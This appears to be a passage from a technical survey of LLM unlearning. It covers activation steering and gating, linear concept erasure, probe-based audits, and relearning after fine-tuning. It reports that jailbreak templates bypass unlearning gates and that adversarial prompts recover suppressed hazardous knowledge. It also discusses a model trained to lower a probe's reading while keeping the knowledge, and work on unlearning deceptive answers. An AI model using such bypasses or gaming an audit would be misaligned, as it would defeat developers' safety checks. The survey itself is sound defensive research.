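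If a developer projected out v instead of steering along it, having v perpendicular to r would remove the squared-mean term from the distortion formula but leave the variance term. Activations on retained texts can vary widely along v even if their mean along v is zero.

### Applying the edit only to matching prompts

GUARD-IT's edit is large. At α = 0.2, the setting for Llama-3.2-1B, an activation perpendicular to v rotates by about 11°. The squared length of this change is 4% of the activation's squared length, about 80 times as much as from projecting out a random direction in that model's 2,048 dimensions.

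The method uses a gate to limit the edit's effect on unrelated text. A separate small model turns each prompt into a vector, and the edit runs only if that vector's cosine similarity with the centre of any forget cluster is at least 0.55. In a test on TOFU, the gate triggered the edit on 86% of forget questions and 1% of unrelated ones.

When Turani and colleagues removed the gate and the clusters and steered every input with one vector, utility on Llama-3.2-1B fell from 0.60 to 0.00. On the 3B model it fell from 0.67 to 0.52 or 0.54, depending on the forget set. Utility is a harmonic mean of several measures, so it falls to near zero if any one of them does. With the gate on, utility on the 1B model stayed at 0.60 for every layer and strength they tried. But the gate almost never applied the edit to the retained questions, so we can learn almost nothing from their scores about how harmful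 the edit is.

Another control kept the gate but replaced the steering with an instruction to refuse. Utility was again 0.60, but the forgetting score on the smaller forget set was 0.13, compared with 0.68 for steering. The gate therefore preserves utility, while the steering lowers the probability of the forgotten answers.

GUARD-IT lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, from 43.10% to 26.47%, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. The model's margin over random guessing shrank by 92% on the WMDP questions and by 2.5% on MMLU. RMU, which trains the weights, reached 28.20% on WMDP and 57.50% on MMLU. Dang and colleagues had found no strength at which their inference-time edits lowered WMDP accuracy alone, but they applied the same formula to every question.

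A gate can fail to trigger on forget questions, which then run through the unedited model. Wrapping those questions in jailbreak templates reduced the share that triggered the gate from 86% to 74%. A harmless question close to the forget topic can also trigger the gate.

### Reading the edit from directions that retained text hardly uses

*Nullify* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds the protection into the edit instead of adding a separate gate. It collects last-token activations from retained prompts and finds the directions along which their mean squared component is smallest. The distortion formula uses the same quantity, which includes the squared mean. The method keeps the 75% of directions with the smallest values and lets the edit depend only on them.

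The paper writes the edit as a matrix multiplied by the prompt's activation. Every forget prompt has the same target, so the matrix reduces to a product of two vectors:

h → h + α(aᵀh*)r

Here h* is the activation at the prompt's last token, and the edit adds the same vector at every prompt token. The vector r is the average activation after the memorised answer minus the average after "I don't know". The vector a lies in the protected subspace, and ridge regression fits it so that aᵀh* is close to 1 on forget prompts. Since retained activations are small in that subspace, aᵀh* should be close to 0 on retained prompts. So a acts as a linear probe whose output sets how much of the edit each prompt receives. In the earlier terms, a is the filter and r is the pattern.

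When Nullify edited Llama-2-7B-chat to forget 5% of TOFU, the model's utility stayed at 0.62. Its forget quality was 0.96, above TOFU's passing threshold of 0.05. Forget quality is the p-value of a test that compares the edited model's answers with those of a model retrained without the forget set.

Zhai and colleagues then removed one component at a time:

| Version | Strength α | Forget quality | Utility |
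|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −2.0 | 0.965 | 0.622 |
| No protected subspace | −0.3 | 0.270 | 0.360 |
| Random vector of the same length instead of r | −2.0 | 0.466 | 0.600 |

Without the protected subspace, utility was only 0.36 at the best strength and fell to 0.01 at α = −1.0, probably because the regression then uses only forget prompts. Questions about different authors have similar activations, so a vector that gives 1 on forget questions gives close to 1 on retained questions too.

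The random vector preserved utility almost as well as r, which again suggests that the protection comes from choosing which prompts to edit. The paper describes forget quality as halved, but a p-value of 0.466 still comfortably passes TOFU's test. Because a random vector applied to the right prompts was enough to make the model look retrained, this ablation is weak evidence that r captures the memorised knowledge.

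On the retain set, the average probability of the correct answer fell from 0.99 to 0.86, although the wording of the answers barely changed. The overall utility score also obscures this drop, because small gains on questions about real authors and world facts offset it. The retained prompts evidently still have some component in the protected subspace, even though the method used the retain set to build that subspace.

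### When the concept overlaps with useful knowledge

Hazardous texts differ from ordinary ones partly because they are about biology or computing, subjects the model should still know. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that linear erasure involves an unavoidable conflict in this case.

Let one label mark whether a text is hazardous and another mark whether it is about biology. Suppose an edit hides the hazard label within each subject, so that hazardous and harmless texts have the same mean, m₁ for biology and m₀ for everything else. Across all the texts, the difference between the hazardous and harmless means is

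(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀)

where π₁ is the share of biology among hazardous texts and π₀ its share among harmless ones. If these shares differ, hiding the hazard label overall as well requires m₁ = m₀, which also hides whether a text is about biology. An edit can't hide the hazard label both overall and within subjects while keeping a linear signal for the subject.

If 80% of the hazardous texts and 5% of the harmless texts are about biology, the difference between their mean activations includes 0.75 times the difference between biology and other subjects. Projecting out the overall difference would therefore disturb harmless biology too. A developer can reduce the overlap with harmless biology by comparing hazardous biology texts with harmless biology texts instead of general text from Wikipedia.

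He and colleagues tested the prediction on image embeddings, not language models. For all four vision models, face attributes remained readable after LEACE among images with the same task label. In chest X-rays, the presence of a chest tube was strongly associated with the diagnosis, and ordinary LEACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at diagnosis. A version of LEACE that removes only the differences within each diagnosis recovered most of that accuracy. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it left the chest tube about as hard to detect as ordinary LEACE did.

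Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, take the other side of the trade-off. Their method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version), erases the concept across the whole dataset but preserves the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label. It is the smallest linear edit P that satisfies

PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy

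where Σ_xz is the covariance of the activations with the concept and Σ_xy their covariance with the task.

For example, suppose h₁ and h₂ are uncorrelated coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance with the concept lies along (1, 0), and their covariance with the task lies along (1, 1). An orthogonal projection replaces (h₁, h₂) with (0, h₂), which changes the task covariance to (0, 1). SPLINCE replaces it with (h₂, h₂), which leaves the task covariance at (1, 1). If a later layer reads the task as h₁ + h₂, the orthogonal projection halves that sum's covariance with the task, while SPLINCE preserves it. The orthogonal projection therefore does more damage to this task, even though its mean squared change is 1 and SPLINCE's is 2.

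Both edits retain the same information, h₂. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier retrained without a penalty makes identical predictions after any two projections that remove the same directions. The choice of projection matters when the classifier is retrained with a penalty or is not retrained. The later layers of a language model usually stay fixed after an inference-time edit, so where the projection puts the remaining information matters for unlearning.

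SPLINCE can't help when the concept and the task have the same direction after whitening, because no edit can both delete and preserve that direction. It also changes the activations at least as much as LEACE does, because LEACE is the smallest edit that deletes the concept. General capability has no single label, so a developer would have to choose which tasks to protect, and each one would restrict the edit further.

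### Training with a retain loss

Training can adapt the later computation to the edit, and a retain loss penalises changes on ordinary text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, combine this with directions from a sparse autoencoder. They rank its features by how strongly they respond to cybersecurity text relative to ordinary text, and build two subspaces, one from the features most relevant to the topic and one from the least relevant. The training has three parts:

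1. Push the activations of forget text towards a random target in the irrelevant subspace.
2. Keep the activations of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, close to their original values.
3. Penalise weight changes outside the relevant subspace.

The method was compared with several others on Gemma-2-2B-it. GSM8K is a set of school math problems that require worked solutions. All scores are percentages.

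| Method | WMDP-Cyber | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.59 | 43.75 | 56.83 | 49.20 |
| Gradient ascent | 29.14 | 0.76 | 50.94 | 46.39 |
| NPO | 28.18 | 0.83 | 52.35 | 41.62 |
| RMU | 27.13 | 39.80 | 56.00 | 47.12 |
| Steering one feature, no training | 29.94 | 0.00 | 35.79 | 0.00 |
| Subspace projection | 23.91 | 42.08 | 55.55 | 48.47 |

Subspace projection lowered accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions to the level of guessing and reduced the MMLU score by 1.3 points. Steering a single feature on every input reduced MMLU by 21 points and removed less of the hazardous knowledge. Ungated steering similarly destroyed utility in the GUARD-IT experiment.

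The comparison with RMU is closely matched, because both methods used the same layers, push strength and retain weight. It is less clear which part of the new method helped. The published algorithm draws a new random vector for every batch. If those vectors average to zero, the expected loss is lowest when the forget activation is zero, and the choice of the irrelevant subspace hardly matters. In that case, the improvement might come mainly from the restriction on the weights.

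Adding a retain loss also doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its general capability. Gradient ascent and NPO both used one on the same Wikipedia text, plus a penalty on changes in the output probabilities, but the resulting models lost nearly all their ability to solve mathematics problems. A low weight on the retain loss may also explain part of the drop in MMLU score under representational ablation.

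### What carries over to probe directions

GUARD-IT steers along an average activation with the average for retained data removed, Nullify adds a difference of means, and the sparse-autoencoder method uses directions from the autoencoder's decoder. None of these three methods removes the direction given by a trained probe's weights, so their forgetting scores are weak evidence of how well removing that direction would work.

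Some ways of protecting general capability work wherever the direction came from. A developer can gate any edit so that it applies only to certain inputs. Before changing the model, they can also compute the mean squared component along ŵ of the activations on retained text. If it is high, they can train the probe only on dimensions that retained text hardly uses. The probe's direction then lies within those dimensions, and projecting it out makes that probe's score constant.

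Restricting the direction like this also makes the edit more likely to have little effect. The dimensions that ordinary text hardly uses may also be ones that forget text hardly uses or that later layers hardly read. Nullify partly avoids this problem by reading from those dimensions and writing along a different vector, which can have any strength. Projecting out ŵ can't do this because it reads and writes along the same direction.

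### What MMLU misses

An MMLU question needs only one correct letter, while a GSM8K problem needs a worked solution with a long run of acceptable tokens. If an edit gave each token a 3% chance of ruining the solution, only about 5% of 100-token solutions would be correct. This may be why, in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, MMLU scores stayed above 50% after gradient ascent and NPO while GSM8K scores fell below 1%.

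Fluency can also decline while utility stays the same. On Llama-3.2-1B, raising GUARD-IT's strength to 0.3 or more at layers 1 to 12 lowered the model's fluency score to between 0.60 and 0.70, compared with about 0.9 for the unedited model, while utility stayed at 0.60. The fluency score, computed only on answers to forget questions, is the probability a classifier assigns to an answer being clean text rather than gibberish.

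An average over many subjects can hide a large loss in a field close to the unlearned one, as it did with Li and colleagues' CUT. If the 57 MMLU subjects count equally, a drop in computer security accuracy from 70% to 25% lowers the average by only 0.8 points, about the same as GUARD-IT's total loss on Zephyr.

Unlike multiple choice, open-ended answers can also reveal what the model produces in place of the missing knowledge. Turani and colleagues asked about an invented author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. After the edit, the 3B model made the mother a florist and the father a chef. The benchmark counts this as successful forgetting, though a user would get a fluent, false answer. The same kind of error on a question near the forget topic would be damage to knowledge the edit was meant to preserve.

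A careful study of a probe-direction edit would report:

- the mean and variance of the component along ŵ on forget text and on retained text, with the mean squared change as a share of the activation's squared length;
- forgetting and capability at several strengths, so that readers can compare methods at equal forgetting;
- the same results for several random directions that move the activations equally far;
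- accuracy above guessing, with confidence intervals, on a model that is well above guessing before the edit;
- separate scores for harmless subjects close to the target;
- prediction loss on ordinary text, worked mathematics and the fluency and truth of open-ended answers;
- for a gated edit, how often the gate fires on forget, neighbouring and unrelated prompts, and the capability scores with the edit forced on for every prompt.

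## Does the unlearning survive relearning and independent testing?

In many unlearned models, a classifier that played no part in the unlearning can still detect the information, a short round of fine-tuning brings the behaviour back, or both. A model trained against a probe direction is especially hard to audit, because a new probe's score can drop to 0% while the information is still there.

### A probe that gets every label wrong

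Rupa and Andy audited Pythia-70M after alignment training, which penalises differences along the probe direction between memorised passages and their paraphrases. They fitted a new logistic regression probe to six of the seven text pairs, tested it on the seventh, and repeated this until every pair had been held out. At the last layer, the probe mislabelled every held-out text. An auditor who looked only for low accuracy would have taken this as complete erasure.

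A probe that knows nothing should score about 50%, not 0%. Reversing the sign of the weights turns a probe that is always wrong into one that is always right, so Rupa and Andy recommend reporting a corrected accuracy, max(acc, 1 − acc). They found accuracies below 50% in all four models they edited:

| Model | Edit | Raw accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small character-level model | Alignment | 18.9% | 81.1% |
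| Pythia-70M, average of four runs | Alignment | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| GPT-2 Medium | Projecting out two directions | 6.1% | 93.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Alignment | 41.7% | 58.3% |

The Pythia row comes from a slightly different version of the audit than the one that gave 0%.

Corrected accuracy uses the larger of the number of pairs a probe gets right and the number it gets wrong, so its chance level is above 50%. If a probe guesses at random on seven held-out pairs, the larger number averages 4.6, or 65.6% of seven. With thirty pairs, the average is 57.2%. Picking the best layer raises the chance level further. When Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels 200 times, the 95th percentile of the best corrected accuracy over five layers was 92.9%. The 100% reading on the aligned Pythia is above that threshold, but the 89.3% average is not.

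Rupa and Andy conclude from the 100% reading that the classes remain fully separable. The leave-one-out test itself could also produce the reversal. Let dᵢ be the activation for memorised passage i minus the activation for its paraphrase, and suppose that alignment has made the seven differences sum to zero. The six pairs left after removing pair j then have an average difference of −dⱼ/6. A heavily penalised probe follows that average, so the gap between its scores for the held-out passage and its paraphrase is proportional to

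(−dⱼ/6)ᵀdⱼ = −‖dⱼ‖²/6.

This is negative for every j, so the probe ranks every held-out pair the wrong way round. The two classes still have equal means over the whole set, which is the condition for linear erasure on those texts. Reversing the probe works here only because the held-out pair helped to balance the sum, so it might fail on a memorised passage that the alignment never used. The GPT-2 result fits this explanation, because the projection there also removed directions fitted to the differences between the classes. Testing the reversed probe on passages outside the alignment set would show which explanation is right.

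### Other classifiers and other tokens

Rupa and Andy then let the auditor choose from eight families of classifier, including kernel methods and ensembles. On the last token, where they had applied the penalty, the best family reached a corrected accuracy of 89.6%, compared with 95.5% on the unedited model, so alignment had made the information only slightly harder to read.

The training had even less effect on the activations averaged over all tokens. A new logistic regression probe scored between 91.4% and 95.5% on these averages at depths three to five, and the strongest of the eight families scored 97.9%. The training changed the token that the penalty covered, but the same information could still be read from the other tokens.

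Applying the penalty to the averaged activations largely fixed this for linear probes. Their corrected accuracy fell to 54.8% at depth three, below the 65.6% that coin flips would give. The best nonlinear classifier at that depth still scored 78.9%, but this is weak evidence that information survived, because the auditor picked the best of several classifiers on seven pairs. At the last layer, the corrected accuracy returned to 92.9%. The auditor and the training used the same averages, so this test is less independent than the one that exposed the problem.

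Mistral-7B had a similar gap. At the five depths that Rupa and Andy aligned, corrected accuracy fell from at least 98.8% to between 50.0% and 71.4%, but at the other depths it was still as high as 88.1%. An audit therefore has to cover layers, tokens and classifiers that the training didn't target.

### When behaviour changes but the activations stay readable

Unlearning methods that don't use the probe change its accuracy little or not at all. On Pythia-70M, the probe's corrected accuracy at the last layer was 92.9% before unlearning. It did not change after gradient ascent, NPO or IDK, and it fell to 85.7% after RMU.

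A more surprising result came from the small character-level model that had memorised nine secrets. Rupa and Andy trained it to imitate a second network, which had been trained on the same prompts with random continuations and so had memorised none of the secrets. The probability of recall fell from 0.98 to 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, and perplexity barely changed. However, a probe at depth three still separated secret prompts from controls with 92.2% accuracy, compared with 58.9% in the network it imitated. Models can therefore give nearly the same outputs even when their activations are quite different.

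Unlearning can succeed even when the activations remain readable. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* targets false answers given under pressure, for example when the system prompt tells the model to please a user who is wrong. Each forget example pairs a question asked under pressure with the same question asked neutrally, and one version of the training teaches the model to give its neutral answer in both cases. Deceptive answers fell from 66.6% to 0.7% on QwQ-32B and from 50.4% to 2.5% on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

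The probe that still separated the two kinds of prompt after this training detects the pressure rather than the deception, and a useful model's activations should still reflect its system prompt's instructions. This version of the training had already made QwQ too insensitive to those instructions, since it kept only 2 of 30 secrets that it was told to keep, compared with 27 before. The researchers also tried to predict from the activations which questions the original model would answer deceptively, but barely beat chance, so their probes can't show whether the tendency to deceive remains.

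Tests of behaviour can also give conflicting results. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, trained models to predict hazardous text badly, while blocking any weight change that would act on the main directions used by similar but harmless questions. On Qwen3.5-4B, the share of open-ended hazardous requests the model answered fell from 17.92% to 1.54%, but accuracy on WMDP-Cyber, the multiple-choice test of the same field, fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%. The model had mostly learned to refuse. SmolLM3-3B almost never refused before the training and hardly refused afterwards. On Granite-4.2-3B, WMDP-Cyber accuracy fell from 38.4% to 28.1%, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%.

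A low WMDP score doesn't guarantee that unlearning will hold up under other tests either. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) tested two unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B on the biology part of WMDP, one made with RMU and the other with SimNPO, a variant of NPO. When asked the questions directly, the RMU model scored 24.98% and the SimNPO model 26.08%. Under the most effective of several adversarial tests, they scored 28.12% and 60.09%. RMU was more robust, but it also lowered accuracy on harmless questions close to the hazardous topics from 100% to 26%, about the level of guessing.

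### What happens after more fine-tuning

In the deception study, ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive answers brought much of the behaviour back. QwQ's rate of false answers on other questions rose from 1.1% to 65.2%, and the DeepSeek model's rose from 4.9% to 82.5%. An automatic text matcher produced these rates, and it overcounts somewhat. Examples that the unlearning had never used worked about as well. The same ten examples made the original models give false answers to only 44% and 31% of the questions they had answered honestly, so the unlearned models were partly recovering an old behaviour instead of learning a new one. A hundred steps of fine-tuning on honest answers to related questions left the unlearned models' rates at 2.2% and 5.8%.

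Rupa and Andy saw the same contrast in a small model with one secret. After edits to its attention or feed-forward weights, training on the secret restored it within one to three steps. Fifty steps of training on background text that didn't contain the secret never raised the secret's probability above 0.0026 in the edited model they tested. They didn't run this test on alignment, so we don't know whether training against the probe direction makes a secret harder to restore.

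Fine-tuning on harmless data can restore unlearned knowledge in other settings too. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) unlearned the names of invented authors from the TOFU benchmark. Fine-tuning on questions about other authors, phrased like the forgotten questions, then restored more names than fine-tuning on differently phrased questions about the forgotten authors. Paraphrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning reduced the recovery. Probe directions may have a similar weakness, because researchers often train probes on prompts built from a few templates.

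Studies disagree about which methods best resist relearning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or IDK quickly recovered the forgotten answers, while its own method resisted better, though not as well as retraining. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), NPO resisted best of the methods tested, and one version stayed close to a model that had never seen the forget set. The tests differed in difficulty, since the first fine-tuned on the forget set itself, which teaches the answers again, and the second used only a tenth of it. Either result is hard to interpret unless a model retrained without the data goes through the same fine-tuning.

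Developers can train a model to resist relearning by simulating later fine-tuning during unlearning. In the deception study, this kept QwQ's rate of false answers at 4.0% after ten fine-tuning steps on deceptive examples, but the rate was 85.7% after 25 steps. The extra training also made the model even less responsive to its system prompt.

Ronchetti's fine-tuning test is weak evidence that the method resists relearning. WMDP-Cyber accuracy didn't rise during 100 steps of fine-tuning, but unlearning had lowered it by only about one point, as Ronchetti acknowledges, so there was almost nothing to recover. That drop is about the same size as the standard error of a single score on the 1,987 questions.

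### Can an internal test predict recovery?

*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 398 publicly available models that had unlearned some of TOFU's authors. The researchers translated activations in the middle and later layers into words, using an estimate of how the remaining layers would transform them. They counted how often an unlearned author's name ranked among the top ten words when the model didn't output it. In 85% of the models, this happened more often than in a model that had never seen those authors. The typical model had closed less than a third of the gap between the original model and that baseline.

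The researchers fine-tuned some of the models on questions about some of the forgotten authors, then tested them on questions about the others. Models with higher internal-access scores recovered in fewer steps (a rank correlation of −0.70) and recovered more answers (0.35). Among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting, the correlation with answers recovered was only 0.18. The scores did not predict which facts would return.

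Song and colleagues added a term to the unlearning loss that penalizes internal access to the knowledge. As they raised its weight from 0 to 10, measured access fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that returned after fine-tuning rose from 28.3% to 38.7%. Training had lowered the measurement without removing the knowledge. Alignment could have the same weakness because it also trains a model to lower a particular reading of its activations, but the two penalties differ enough that this needs its own experiment.

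Other models did resist recovery of the knowledge. Song and colleagues measured how deeply each model had lost the knowledge with a separate method that copies activations between models. Among models trained with gradient ascent and a retain loss, 2.5% of answers returned in those that had lost the knowledge deeply, compared with 80.0% in those that had lost it only shallowly. An internal measurement is therefore most useful as an audit when the model hasn't been trained to pass it.

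### Why hiding a readout is weaker than removing knowledge

A toy model shows why a few examples can bring back so much. In it, the score for the right answer to question i is gaᵢ, where aᵢ is a stored fact and g is a link that all the facts share. Setting either g or every aᵢ to zero hides every answer. The gradient of the score is aᵢ with respect to g, and g with respect to aᵢ.

If g is zero but the facts remain, training on one question changes only g, which restores all the other answers too. If instead the facts are gone and g remains, the same training changes only that question's aᵢ, and the other answers stay lost. Deeb and Roger's experiment matches the first case, because retraining on some facts restored others. The first case also fits Song and colleagues' finding that they could predict recovery for a whole model but not for a single fact.

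Removing a probe direction is closer to changing g. Orthogonalising a weight matrix with 4,096 output dimensions against that direction leaves its output along the other 4,095 unchanged and most of the stored associations intact. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, recovered much of the knowledge that unlearning had hidden along a single direction.

Removing stored knowledge probably requires knowing where it is stored. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines the unwanted knowledge to chosen parameters during training and then removes it from them. The resulting models resisted adversarial fine-tuning, unlike models that underwent ordinary unlearning. But developers can't use the method on an existing model, because they have to choose the topic before training, and they also lose some computing efficiency.

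### When suppression is enough

*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, argues that suppression is a more practical goal than complete removal. Complete removal may require changing all of a model's parameters, which is hard to do at scale and can damage the model's other abilities. It is also hard to guarantee. If users can only send prompts to a model on the developer's servers, they can't fine-tune it or switch off an edit to its activations, so they can't use a fact that stays in the weights but never reaches the output.

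This argument is sound for hazardous knowledge if the developer doesn't offer fine-tuning and the suppression withstands determined prompting. SimNPO's jump from 26% to 60% shows that suppression can fail without any change to the weights. A developer who relies on it should therefore put more effort into testing with adversarial prompts than with probes, since users never see the activations.

Suppression is a poor way to meet a request for deletion. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper and colleagues warn that treating removal and suppression as interchangeable creates confusion about whether a method can satisfy the law. Suppression is also inadequate for a model with public weights, because anyone can fine-tune a copy or, if the edit is applied at inference, run the model without it.
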